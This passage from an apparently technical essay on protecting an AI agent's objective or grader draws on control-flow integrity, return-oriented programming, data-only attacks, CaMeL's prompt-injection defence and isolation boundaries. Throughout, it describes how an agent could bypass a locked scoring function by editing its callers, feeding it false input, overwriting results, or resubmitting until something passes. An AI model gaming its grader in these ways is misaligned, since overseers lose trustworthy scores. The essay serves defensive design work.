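    sort(a, lt)
    sort(b, gt)
```

Both calls to `sort` are direct and need no label. The computed transfers do:

| Transfer | Legitimate destinations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `sort` calls the comparison rule | the start of `lt`, the start of `gt` | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt` returns | the point in `sort` just after the comparison | 23 |
| `sort` returns | the point in `sort2` after the first call, the point after the second | 55 |

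When `sort` has finished the first list, it should return to the point after the first call. But an attacker who changes the return address at that moment can send execution to the point after the second call, and `sort2` will finish without ever sorting the second list. The check finds a 55 there and lets the return through. Giving the two points different labels wouldn't fix this, because `sort` has a single return instruction that legitimately goes to one point on some occasions and to the other on others. The right destination depends on which call came last, and a graph drawn up in advance can't record that. (Making a separate copy of `sort` for each caller would work here, at the price of a larger program, but a designer can't do this for functions that call themselves.)

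Label 17 has a similar weakness. An attacker who overwrites the function pointer can make `sort` use `gt` on the first list, which then comes out in reverse order. Likewise, if a program calls its scoring function through a pointer and the graph allows either of two scoring functions at that call, CFI does not ensure that the program uses the right one.

### The shadow stack

Programs normally keep return addresses on the call stack, in ordinary writable memory, so an overflow can reach them. A shadow stack is a protected second record of return addresses. Each call adds an entry, and each return has to go to the address in the latest entry. In the example, the first call to `sort` records the point after that call, so `sort` can return only there. The swap of `lt` for `gt` remains possible because it involves a call, not a return.

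The second record is useful only if the attacker can't write to it. Abadi and colleagues kept it in a separate segment of memory and relied on CFI to ensure that only the code they added at calls and returns could use that segment. Without CFI, an attacker might have jumped into the middle of a long instruction whose bytes, read from that point, happened to redirect the segment.

Abadi and colleagues also point out that a protected history of calls would allow stricter rules, for instance that one function may run at most as often as another. A designer of the planning loop might want such a rule for `carry_out` and `score`. They raise the possibility that such rules could prevent some confused deputy attacks.

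### The guarantee and its assumptions

*A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, a companion paper by Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, gives the exact guarantee. Their model of a computer has a code memory, a data memory, some registers (small storage slots inside the processor) and a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. At any moment, the attacker can replace everything in data memory and most registers, but cannot change code memory, the program counter or the few registers that the checks use.

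Write pc_i for the program counter after i steps, and succ(pc_i) for the set of addresses that the graph allows next. If the program has passed verification and starts at its first instruction, then every step is one of two things:

- an attack step, with pc_{i+1} = pc_i, or
- a step with pc_{i+1} ∈ succ(pc_i).

Execution stays on the control-flow graph even if the attacker controls all data memory. If the graph contains no route to a dangerous library function, that function never runs. The proof covers a simplified machine language without threads or dynamically loaded libraries, and Abadi and colleagues did not attempt one for the x86 processors they used in their experiments.

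A simple, separate verifier confirms that the labels and checks are in place in the finished program. The tool that inserts them is complicated, but a mistake in it can't void the guarantee, because the verifier would reject the result. This keeps the tool out of the trusted computing base, in keeping with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

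1. **Unique labels.** The bit patterns that serve as labels appear nowhere else in the code. Otherwise some unintended spot could pass for a legitimate destination. With 32-bit patterns this is easy to arrange.
2. **Non-writable code.** The program cannot modify its own code while it runs. Otherwise an attacker could overwrite a check.
3. **Non-executable data.** The processor refuses to run data as code. Otherwise an attacker could write new instructions into data memory and put the expected label in front of them.

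Control-flow integrity also assumes that the program cannot use the operating system to lift the restrictions on its memory. Abadi and colleagues write that "in general, assumptions are often vulnerabilities".

### An agent that can edit the callers

CFI assumes that code is not writable, so an agent that can rewrite the callers falls outside its threat model. The checks are code in the caller, and an agent that can delete the call to `score` can delete them too. Abadi and colleagues note in the theory paper that an attacker with access to code memory "could trivially create new code" outside the control-flow graph and run it.

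A second version of CFI works on a machine where a program's instructions can write to code memory, but it still prevents those writes. It adds a check before every write, which stops the program if the address lies outside data memory. This preserves the guarantee, but a self-modifying agent would halt the first time it tried to modify itself.

In their 2005 paper, Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that self-modifying code, code generated at run time and unexpected loading of new code are all somewhat problematic. They were reassured that most software is rather static. Even the Apache web server, which administrators can extend with modules, has a configuration that limits the possible modules before the server starts. Their reasoning was sound for web servers, but an agent whose job is to write and run code is not static in this way.

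A software agent would more likely edit a source file, rebuild the program and restart it. The running program then never modifies its own code, so all three assumptions hold, but CFI still doesn't help. If the agent has removed the call to `score` from the source, the control-flow graph built from the new program won't contain that call, and CFI will enforce the loop without it.

A designer could instead write the policy by hand and have a verifier, out of the agent's reach, refuse to start any program that breaks it. This might be feasible if the policy only requires every route to `carry_out` to pass through `score`, and the agent could still improve other parts of the loop. However, the protection then comes from controlling which programs may start. The verifier also can't distinguish an improved predictor from a corrupted one, which was the problem with the small guard in ring 0.

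### Cost and deployment

CFI was fast enough to be practical from the start. On standard benchmark programs, Abadi and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 16%, ranging from 0 to 45%, and the program files grew by 8% on average. With a shadow stack, the average slowdown was 21%. Earlier protected shadow stacks had slowed two of the same programs by 729% and 1900%.

Compilers and processors have since taken over enforcing control-flow integrity, with policies of varying precision. *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) surveys the schemes in use. Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++, lets a function pointer reach only functions with a matching type, meaning the same kinds of arguments and return value. The types of `lt` and `gt` match, so even this policy allows the swap. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard is coarser and lets any indirect call reach any function on a single list.

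Intel's processors support control-flow integrity with indirect branch tracking and a shadow stack. With indirect branch tracking, an indirect call or jump must land on a special marker instruction, or the processor raises a fault. All the markers are the same, so the hardware cannot distinguish label 17 from label 55. The shadow stack works much as the 2005 version did, except that the processor maintains it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack* explains that the processor stores the return address on both stacks at each call and compares the two copies at each return.

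Arm calls its own markers branch target identification. *CVA6-CFI* (2026), which covers similar extensions for RISC-V processors, also describes Arm's pointer authentication, in which the processor computes a code from the return address, stores it in the address's unused upper bits and checks it before returning. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Guarded Control Stack support for AArch64 Linux*, newer Arm designs add a shadow stack called Guarded Control Stack, and a program can lock this protection on so that the program cannot later disable it.

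Operating system support lags behind the hardware. *A technical deep dive into Intel CET Implementation in Linux* (Tharwani, 2026) dates indirect branch tracking for the Linux kernel to May 2022 and shadow stacks for ordinary programs to October 2023. *Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking* (Patel, 2026) reported in May 2026 that ordinary Linux programs still could not turn on branch tracking, although compilers had been inserting the markers for some time. One obstacle, raised in Patel's exchange with another developer, is that a running program often combines libraries with and without the markers. The second version of Patel's proposed change, from June 2026, avoids this by making the protection all-or-nothing for each thread. It also suspends enforcement while a program handles signals, which are interruptions sent by the kernel.

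Mixed libraries are a problem for compiler-based CFI as well. Becker and colleagues examined 33 Android system images and found that every program they analysed depended on at least one unprotected library. Clang's scheme has no information about legitimate destinations inside such a library, so it allows every indirect call into it. The two Windows builds they examined did better, with 2.63% of files unprotected. Houy and Bartel (2024), in *Twenty years later*, detected CFI in about 30% of the binaries in Android 13 and under 1% of those in Ubuntu and Debian. A lack of guidance may be part of the reason, since Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity*, observe that developers get no direction on how to apply CFI to real software.

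Two details of these systems matter more for an agent than for the usual attacker. First, programs that generate code as they run, such as the JavaScript engine V8, have to write Intel's markers into the new code themselves. A marker therefore shows only that whoever produced the code put it there, and an agent that produces code can put one anywhere. Second, the Linux kernel turns shadow stacks off each time a process starts a new program, and the new program's startup code has to turn them on again. Tharwani describes a setting that makes the startup code leave them off, which is useful for debugging and for old software. An agent that controls how programs start could also use this setting.

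### Frozen callers and editable data

CFI is more useful when the callers are frozen and the agent can change only data. It would have prevented every exploit that Abadi and colleagues studied except the Nimda computer worm. The others, including the Blaster and Slammer worms, all had to leave the control-flow graph at some point. Nimda relied on software that misparsed input strings, such as web addresses, and consequently launched a command shell. Abadi and colleagues also ran 18 test attacks against programs with CFI, and none succeeded.

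Of these attacks, Nimda is the closest to the U and Q case. In both, intact code makes a permitted call on bad input, so no control transfer leaves the control-flow graph.

CFI can't even guarantee that `score` runs in the planning loop as written. Suppose the code is read-only, CFI and a shadow stack are in force, and the attacker controls all data. The loop calls `score` once for each plan, so it never calls it when the list of plans is empty. The control-flow graph must therefore include a path from the top of the loop straight to the line that picks the best plan. An attacker could empty the list, write favourable numbers into `value`, and reach `carry_out` without calling `score`.

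The designer can close this route by scoring the winning plan again immediately before `carry_out`, so that every path to the action passes through the call to `score`. CFI then guarantees that call, but the attacker can still change the plan in memory between the two steps, so the agent may carry out a different plan from the one `score` received.

An agent in practice will often control much less than all of data memory. The table shows which of the four conditions survive, with `score` itself locked in every case:

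| What the agent can change | Scoring unaltered | Score called | Input true | Output decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calling code | Yes | No | No | No |
| All data, with callers frozen under CFI | Instructions yes, parameters no | Only if every path to the action includes the call | No | No |
| Sensor readings only, with callers frozen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No row guarantees that the input is true. The last row assumes that the program has no memory error through which a sensor reading could give the agent wider control. If the program has such an error, CFI limits the damage to what the middle row allows, which is roughly what CFI was designed to do.

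Configuration files belong somewhere between the last two rows. If a frozen test program reads a setting that controls whether the slow tests run, its control-flow graph contains a path that runs them and a path that doesn't, and whoever edits the setting picks the path. The designer has to freeze the setting as well or remove the choice from the program.

Processor-level CFI is a worse fit for prompts. A language model runs much the same sequence of machine instructions for any prompt. The surrounding program then reads the model's output and calls the tool specified there. Because the model may legitimately use any of its tools, the control-flow graph has to allow calls to all of them. A useful graph for such an agent would have to describe tool calls rather than machine instructions.

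### Plans for tool calls

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define control-flow integrity (CFI) for tool-calling agents. An agent satisfies CFI if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program that specifies which tools run, and in what order, for every possible tool output.

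CaMeL is an existing defence against prompt injection (attacks such as hidden text in a CV). One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes the plan as a Python program. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted material. A malicious email can therefore influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. An attacker who controls data memory under ordinary control-flow integrity (CFI) is in much the same position.

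CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, such as one that stops the agent from emailing private information to someone who has no right to read it. This complements the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), language-model agents typically have access to all their tools whether or not the task requires them, partly because no developer sets a policy for each task and the user may know nothing about security. *AgentGuardian* (2026) contrasts CaMeL with Progent, a language for limiting privilege through detailed rules about tools and data, which can express some constraints on timing but does not require an explicit control-flow graph.

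The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. In the systems that Peters-Gill and colleagues study, one agent delegates work to others by calling them as tools, and each treats its caller as its user. Data that the first agent handled as untrusted can end up in its request to a second agent, which then reads the whole request as a trusted instruction. Each agent has kept to its own plan, but an outsider has influenced what the second plan contains. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, securing each agent separately is never enough in a system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data.

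Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a trusted instruction and a separate channel for untrusted values. The model that writes the receiving agent's plan receives only the instruction. On MultiAgentDojo, their benchmark for such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents individually therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark, even though it leaves a vulnerability. Multi-CaMeL made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest of the five they tested. They ran these experiments without any rules about data, so the security figures reflect only control over the plan.

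For an objective component, this kind of CFI could protect the call to a grader from outside interference. If the plan runs the grader on every path that leads to submitting the work, no web page or email that the agent reads can remove that step. But anyone who can edit the trusted instruction can change the plan, just as an agent that edits source code can change the control-flow graph. The model that writes the plan is also trusted. A model disposed to avoid the grader can write a plan that never calls it, and the system will follow that plan.

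## Attacks that use only a program's own code

CFI assumes that attackers can't change a program's code. Such a program still needs protection, because attackers have found that existing code can do almost anything if it runs in the wrong order or on the wrong data. Their methods show how much protection comes from preventing changes to code alone.

### From injected code to borrowed functions

*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) divides an attack of this kind into two tasks, which are diverting the program from its normal course and then making it do something the attacker wants. In the traditional attack, one buffer overflow achieved both. The oversized input contained machine code and overwrote a return address so that the current function "returned" into that code.

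Defenders responded by making data non-executable. An early Linux patch, by a programmer known as Solar Designer, covered only the call stack, where attackers usually placed the injected code. Later systems extended this protection to all of a program's memory, so that no location could be both writable and executable. Windows and OpenBSD adopted this rule, called W⊕X, and AMD and Intel added hardware support.

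W⊕X stops an attacker from running injected code, but not from reusing code the program has already loaded. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes functions that start other programs. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker overwrites a return address with the address of one of these functions and arranges the nearby data so that the unmodified function runs with arguments the attacker chose.

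Solar Designer, who wrote the patch, knew about this weakness from the start. In a June 1997 message, *Non-executable stack patch*, Solar Designer called return-to-libc probably the best way around the patch and described the patch as "by no means a complete solution". Solar Designer argued that it was still useful because a remote attacker would have to know or guess the exact version of libc on the target machine.

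According to Shacham, defenders went on to deploy W⊕X because return-to-libc seemed much weaker than injected code. An attacker could call one function after another but could not branch or loop. The attacker also depended on the functions already present, so libc's maintainers could perhaps remove the dangerous ones.

### Return-oriented programming

Shacham showed that neither limit was real. Return-oriented programming uses fragments of existing code instead of calling functions. Each fragment ends in a return instruction and is often only two or three instructions long. A return takes the next address from the stack and jumps to it, so an attacker who controls the stack can fill it with a list of addresses that runs the fragments in order. The list is in effect a new program, although it contains only data.

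A gadget consists of one or more fragments and performs a basic operation, such as adding two numbers or branching on a condition. Together, Shacham's gadgets are Turing-complete, so they can express any computation. Removing functions from libc doesn't prevent the attack, because it never calls them.

Some of the fragments are unintended instructions. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, and nothing in memory marks where one stops and the next starts. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address". A processor that starts reading one byte late will often decode a different but valid series of instructions. Shacham's search of one version of libc found thousands of usable sequences.

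These hidden instructions help the attacker but aren't essential. *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have also demonstrated the technique on SPARC processors, where every instruction has the same length and none can hide inside another.

Defenders next tried to detect or prevent return-oriented programming. Some tools watched for many returns in quick succession, and others checked that returns matched calls. One group removed every return instruction from an operating system kernel. Bletsch, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *Jump-Oriented Programming*, got around all of these defences by using fragments that end in jumps instead. One fragment, the dispatcher, works through a table of addresses and launches the others in turn. The table can be anywhere in memory, so the attack no longer relies on the stack. Bletsch and colleagues wrote that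 full control-flow integrity (CFI) was the only existing defence that would still work, but few systems used it, probably because of its complexity and overhead.

### Loosened control-flow integrity

Researchers relaxed the CFI policy to reduce its runtime overhead and to apply it without a program's source code. Coarse-grained schemes use only two or three labels for a whole program. Typically, a return may go to any instruction that follows a call, even if that call was to a different function, and an indirect call may go to the start of almost any function. Their designers believed that the remaining targets were too few for return-oriented programming.

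Two groups refuted this in 2014. Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Out Of Control*, studied schemes that block more than 98% of the places an attacker could otherwise jump to. They built their attack from longer fragments, which begin either just after a call or at the start of a function, since even the strictest of the schemes has to allow jumps to such places. Their exploit against Internet Explorer 8 worked with W⊕X in force and with address randomisation, which puts code at unpredictable places in memory. (They modelled the rules of the CFI scheme instead of running the scheme itself.)

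Davi and colleagues combined the strictest settings of five defences, including Microsoft's EMET tool, into a single policy. Code fragments from one common system library were still enough for arbitrary computation under it. They also adapted existing exploits for Adobe Reader and the media player mPlayer to bypass the policy.

Göktaş and colleagues accept that loose CFI makes attacks harder. They recommend adding a run-time check on returns, such as the shadow stack in the original CFI design.

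The high percentages are misleading because an attacker needs very few targets. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, tested a coarse-grained policy on a deliberately tiny program with a memory error. The program is only about 25 lines long, but it loads libc and other standard code, which brings the number of possible targets to nearly two million:

| | Possible targets | Usable fragments |
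|---|---|---|
| Without CFI | 1,850,580 | 128,929 |
| With coarse-grained CFI | 19,611 | 1,462 |

The policy removed 99.06% of targets by the usual measure, which averages over all the computed transfers in the program. But Carlini and colleagues needed only five fragments to run any code they liked, and they found all five in libc. The average also weights every target equally, however useful it is to an attacker, and it can hide a single transfer with far too many targets. A larger program would contain more fragments, so a scheme that fails on this program is unlikely to protect a web browser.

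A shadow stack would have stopped the attacks that depend on false returns, but it doesn't stop attackers from reusing whole functions. *Counterfeit Object-oriented Programming* (Schuster, Tendyck and colleagues, 2015) describes such an attack on C++ programs. These programs group data into objects, and many objects contain a pointer to a table of the functions that apply to them. The attacker supplies counterfeit objects that make the program's existing code call existing functions in an order the attacker chooses. Each function runs from its beginning and returns to its real caller, so the shadow stack doesn't detect the attack.

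The attack worked against Internet Explorer 10 and Firefox 36. Control-flow integrity (CFI) can prevent it if the policy accurately reflects which C++ functions each line of code could legitimately call, but this is difficult to determine without the source code.

### Control-flow bending

Attacks on loose policies don't show that a tighter one would fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore evaluated the tightest static policy possible, "fully-precise static CFI", which permits exactly those transfers that some legitimate run of the program makes. Forbidding any more would break some legitimate runs. Nobody knows how to implement this policy, so the researchers checked by hand that every transfer in their attacks also occurs in normal use.

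In control-flow bending, as opposed to hijacking, the attacker may alter any data, including return addresses and function pointers, as long as the control-flow integrity (CFI) policy allows each resulting transfer. Code is read-only and data is non-executable. The attacker can write anywhere in data memory but at only one moment, whereas the attacker in Abadi and colleagues' proof can do so at every step. An attack that succeeds under this restriction is stronger evidence against CFI.

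An attacker can bend control flow through common library functions that copy data. Such a function may have hundreds of legitimate callers, and a static policy has to let it return to any of them. An attacker who controls its arguments can make it overwrite its own return address and return to the wrong caller. This is the same weakness as in the `sort2` example, and a shadow stack removes it.

Another attack uses `printf`, a standard function for formatting text. Its formatting language is expressive enough that one call can carry out any computation on the program's memory. The attack makes no false returns, so a shadow stack doesn't stop it.

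The evaluation covered six real programs and had two parts. For each program, Carlini and colleagues first asked whether a known bug would still give an attacker control of memory under CFI. They then assumed that the attacker had this control and asked what the attacker could achieve. The table shows the results for the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can use all of the program's permissions:

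| Program | Known bug gives control of memory | Arbitrary code execution without shadow stack | Arbitrary code execution with shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (PDF reader) | Not established | Yes | No |
| MySQL client (database client) | Not established | Yes | No |

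Carlini and colleagues conclude that powerful attacks remain possible in five of the six programs. They demonstrated control of memory in nginx, smbclient and Wireshark, but had to assume it for Xpdf and MySQL because they could not reproduce the published exploits. In Apache, the sixth program, CFI made the particular bug useless. A different bug that gave control of memory would be enough to take over Apache as well, even with a shadow stack.

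The shadow stack removed arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs, but an attacker with control of memory could still read secrets from all six. "No" in the table means that the researchers failed to find an attack. For nginx, they also had a reason to think that none exists. Its main process can start other programs, but the processes that handle requests contain no path to the code that does so, and a shadow stack keeps the attacker from jumping to it directly.

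The difference between nginx and smbclient matters for agents. smbclient interprets a user's commands and sends them to a file server. An attacker who controls its memory can issue any of those commands, and all the resulting control-flow transfers are legitimate because the program is meant to carry out commands. Carlini and colleagues say that CFI has essentially no value for such a program. So the more a program can do in normal operation, the less protection a control-flow graph provides.

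The attack on Apache protected by a shadow stack targets a loop that resembles the planning loop. For each request, Apache goes through its list of modules and tests whether each one should handle the request. By changing the data these tests use, the attacker can make Apache run a module that executes shell commands, without changing the loop's code.

### Data-only attacks

An attacker may not need to touch a return address or function pointer at all. In a data-only attack, the attacker changes a program's data while every control transfer remains legitimate. (Carlini and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for attacks in which the whole sequence of instructions could also have occurred in a normal run.)

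Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, demonstrated such attacks on widely used kinds of server software. Each attack gained the same privileges as hijacking the program's control flow through the same bug. They suspected that attackers rarely used such attacks only because hijacking control flow was easier.

Three of their examples correspond closely to ways in which an objective component can lose its effect:

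- An SSH server, which lets users log in remotely, keeps a variable that records whether the user has passed a password check. The attacker's message changes this variable to "yes". The server then runs the check, which correctly rejects the password, and lets the attacker in anyway. The output of the check is not decisive. (For the demonstration, the researchers had the server skip a separate test of the message's checksum.)
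- A web server checks that a request doesn't try to reach files outside a permitted directory. The attacker sends an acceptable request, and after the check a memory error makes the server use a different one. The check gave the right answer about a request that the server never carried out.
- Another web server will run programs only from a directory named in its settings. The attacker changes the stored name, and the server applies its unaltered rule to the wrong directory. This is like flipping the value of a rock in the diamonds grid.

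*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that attacks of this kind can be Turing-complete, although they had seemed limited to changing or leaking a few important values. For example, a server might have a line that adds the size of each message to a running total. If a memory error lets the attacker choose which two memory locations the line uses, the line can add any two numbers. Other ordinary lines can copy values or follow pointers. Because the server handles messages in a loop, the attacker can send a series of messages that make these lines perform a long computation. Throughout the attack, the program follows only paths that even a precise control-flow graph allows.

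Hu and colleagues searched nine programs and found 7,518 suitable fragments and 5,052 loops that might connect them. Eight of the nine had fragments for every basic operation. An attacker may not be able to use them all, because a real bug has to reach the fragments and control their inputs. The researchers confirmed by hand that Turing-complete attacks were possible in ProFTPD and Wireshark. In one attack on ProFTPD, a file server, they followed a chain of eight pointers through the server's memory to its private encryption key, although address randomisation had hidden the key's location.

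These attacks have the same structure as the argument about U and Q. The line that adds two numbers adds them correctly, just as U correctly scores a prediction of five diamonds. In both cases, someone else chooses what the trusted code works on, and so determines what it achieves.

But data-oriented programming requires a memory error, and an agent can give an objective component false input without one. When the agent in the grid tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera, the program receives the false reading through the usual channel and stores it where it should. Perfect memory safety would stop every attack described so far in this section, but the agent would still get its reward for the pictures.

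Defences against data-only attacks have the same limit. In *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, Castro, Costa and Harris (2006) proposed a counterpart to CFI that works out in advance which instructions may supply each value, and stops the program if a value comes from anywhere else. This could catch the altered SSH variable. But in the planning loop, `predict` is supposed to supply `outcome`, so a false prediction from a corrupted predictor would pass.

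Even for ordinary software, protection against these attacks remains incomplete. SoftBound prevents only some kinds of memory error in C programs, and Carlini and colleagues cite a 67% slowdown for it. In *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) still considers the threat inadequately addressed, twenty years after Chen and colleagues demonstrated it.

### How far the analogy with AI agents goes

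Unaltered components do not guarantee that a program will behave as intended. An engineer could compare libc with the original, byte for byte, while a return-oriented program was running, and find no difference. Reading each function wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the attack is an order of execution that appears nowhere in the source code. Similarly, verifying that `score` is unaltered is weak evidence about what an AI agent that contains it will do.

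The analogy breaks down because Shacham, Bletsch and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues all assume an attacker who cannot modify the program's code. Such an attacker assembles programs from two-instruction fragments because there is no easier option. An agent that can edit the callers can instead delete the call to `score` or replace the predictor in a few lines of ordinary code.

A self-modifying agent could get around a locked utility function simply by rewriting the code that calls it. Return-oriented programming is poor evidence for this, because it is a technique for attackers who can't add or change code. That restriction makes the exploits hard to write, so their difficulty is no reassurance about an agent that can rewrite the calling code.

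The history is relevant when designers have locked the callers too. Suppose an agent submits its work to a test program and cannot edit that program or any other grading code. The agent is in roughly the position of the attackers described above. It controls some data, and what it can achieve depends on how the fixed code uses that data.

Such an agent would need much less than most of these attackers wanted. Turing-completeness helps an outsider who has no other way to run computations on the victim's machine, but a coding agent can usually run whatever it likes already. To get an undeserved score, it may only have to change one number or one "passed" flag. So the SSH server that rejected the password and opened the session anyway is a better model for a compromised grader than a chain of gadgets. This also suggests that designers should protect the stored result at least as carefully as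 the code that computes it.

Writing the grader in a memory-safe language would block most of the attacks in this section. It would not help if the agent has ordinary permission to write to the results file or the test settings, because the agent can make the same change without exploiting a bug.

Write protection on the calling code is also vulnerable if the agent's own process can remove it. Göktaş and colleagues' exploit used a program's existing code to make part of the program writable, then replaced that part with new code. One of Hu and colleagues' attacks changed the permissions on read-only memory by altering only data. Both programs could change the protection on their own memory, so an attacker who could steer them could change it too.

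## Moving the objective behind an isolation boundary

Write protection fails when the program it constrains can also turn it off. A designer can avoid this by moving the objective component out of the agent's program and behind a boundary that something else enforces. The options differ in what enforces the boundary and in how much hardware and software must work correctly for it to hold.

### Where the component can go

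The least demanding option is to run the grader in a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, and the processor blocks access to the memory of other processes. The kernel controls which memory belongs to which process, so the whole kernel is in the trusted computing base, and engineers have proved only a few small kernels correct. Even with separate processes, if the agent and the grader run under the same user account, the agent can usually stop the grader or replace its program file without exploiting any bug.

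Software fault isolation keeps the objective and the agent in one process, and adds instructions to the agent's code that keep every write and jump inside the agent's own region of memory, much like the write checks in the second version of control-flow integrity. A verifier inspects the code before it runs, so the designer has to trust the verifier, the processor and the kernel. If the agent rewrites its code, the new code has to pass the verifier again after each change.

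CHERI, an extension to processor designs, builds capabilities like Hardy's into the hardware. An ordinary pointer is a number, so a program can compute any address. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the memory it covers, the operations it allows, and a hidden tag. The processor clears the tag if a program tries to forge or widen the pointer. Code that holds no capability for the memory containing `score` can't write there, even in the same process. The designer has to trust the processor and the software that hands out capabilities at the start.

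A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, confines each one to its share of the real machine's memory. A developer can give the agent full control of a virtual machine and keep the grader outside it. The grader's protection then depends on the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (November 2026) reported a flaw in the Linux kernel's hypervisor, introduced by a 2022 security fix. Researchers with a virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean used the flaw to read about 127 GB of the host server's memory. On their own server, they also changed the host kernel's memory. The flaw affected only AMD machines that let virtual machines run further virtual machines inside them, and it had no reported use outside research. But the researchers needed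 only administrator access inside their virtual machine, which an agent with full control of a virtual machine also has.

The hypervisor can read and change everything inside an ordinary virtual machine, so a grader running in one isn't protected from an agent that administers the host. An enclave protects the grader even then. Intel's SGX enclaves hold part of a program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole "confidential" virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has, and detects tampering. The user doesn't have to trust the hypervisor or the host's operating system, but still has to trust AMD, whoever has physical possession of the machine, and the code inside the virtual machine.

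That code can be the weak point. Researchers with local access to Windows 11 ran their own code inside an enclave used by SmartScreen, a Windows security feature, according to The Hacker News' *Four-Byte Write and Timing Bug Let Researchers Run Code in Windows SmartScreen* (2026). Microsoft patched the flaw in September 2026.

A grader on a separate computer shares no memory with the agent's machine, so the agent can reach it only by sending messages. The designer has to trust the software that reads those messages and everyone who can log in to administer the grader. If the agent obtains an administrator's password, the physical separation offers little protection.

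### One scoring request

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program, and the grader runs on a separate computer that the agent can't alter. A scoring request has five steps:

1. The agent's side decides to request a score.
2. It puts together a submission.
3. The submission crosses the boundary, and the grader computes a score.
4. The score crosses back.
5. The agent's side records the score and acts on it.

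The boundary protects the grader's calculation. Everything else belongs to the call path:

| What the agent's side controls | How this can defeat the grader | Redesign that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | It never requests a score | The trusted side starts the evaluation |
| How often and in what order | It submits many versions and keeps the best score, or changes the work after scoring | The trusted side evaluates the final version once |
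| What it submits | It sends something other than the work it did | The trusted side collects the work itself |
| What happens to the reply | It ignores the score or records a different one | The trusted side records and applies the score |

Strengthening the boundary doesn't change the first two columns. In the U and Q case, the prediction code could send its false description of plan C over an encrypted link to a scoring function running on a machine in a locked room, and the function would still return 5.

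Repeated requests can make it likely that a faulty program passes, even when every submission is genuine. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of faulty programs, and its mistakes are independent. If the agent submits 50 faulty programs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

### Moving the call path too

The redesigns in the table all move part of the call path to the trusted side. For the coding agent, the trusted side could pause the agent's virtual machine at a deadline, copy the repaired files from its disk, test them on a fresh machine, and write the score to a database that the agent can't reach. The trainer would read the score from that database. The agent would then influence the result only through the files, which are what the designer wanted to score. Some experiments with self-modifying agents also keep the grader isolated.

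An ordinary hypervisor can do the pausing and copying without the agent's cooperation. Asad and colleagues treat its access to a customer's virtual machine as a threat, but the same access is useful to an evaluator. Putting the agent in a confidential virtual machine would therefore make it harder to supervise.

Allowing only one evaluation has a drawback, since programmers normally run tests many times while they work. The designer can give the agent practice tests to run freely and keep different tests for the final score.

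Collecting evidence independently is easy when the work is a set of files. It is harder when the task is to keep a website running for a week and the only record is a log that the agent's side wrote. An exact copy of that log could still be false, so the trusted side would have to visit the website directly during the week.

A planner has no finished work to collect, so the trusted side could instead run its own predictor and let the agent only propose plans. This would block the U and Q substitution, because the agent would no longer write the descriptions that U scores. But searching for the highest-scoring plan tends to find plans whose results the predictor overestimates. The trusted predictor also has to learn from observations that the agent's actions affect, so the agent would keep some indirect influence over U's input.

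Even the coding grader can't avoid the agent's code entirely, because testing a program means running it. If the submitted program runs in the same process as the tests, it is already inside the boundary meant to keep it out. The grader can instead run it in a third, isolated compartment and examine only its output, but the grade then depends on output from untrusted code.

### False replies to protected code

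*Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) studied a similar dependence in systems that run a trusted program on an untrusted operating system. In Overshadow, the design the paper used as a model, a supervisor encrypts the program's memory whenever the kernel is running. The kernel can't read or change the program, but it still answers the program's system calls. In an Iago attack, the kernel chooses replies that make the program act against its own interests.

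Checkoway and Shacham considered only the numbers that a kernel returns, not any data it supplies. This was enough for serious attacks:

- The Apache web server uses process identification numbers to help keep its random values from repeating. A kernel that reuses a number can make the values repeat, which allows someone to replay a recorded connection. A customer's single payment could go through several times.
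- A malicious kernel could make a four-line program carry out any computation, because the program requested memory through the standard C function for that purpose.
- A server program from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed its private key.

They ran their experiments on ordinary Linux, with address randomisation off, and did not claim to have broken Overshadow. A real protection system might handle some of these replies specially.

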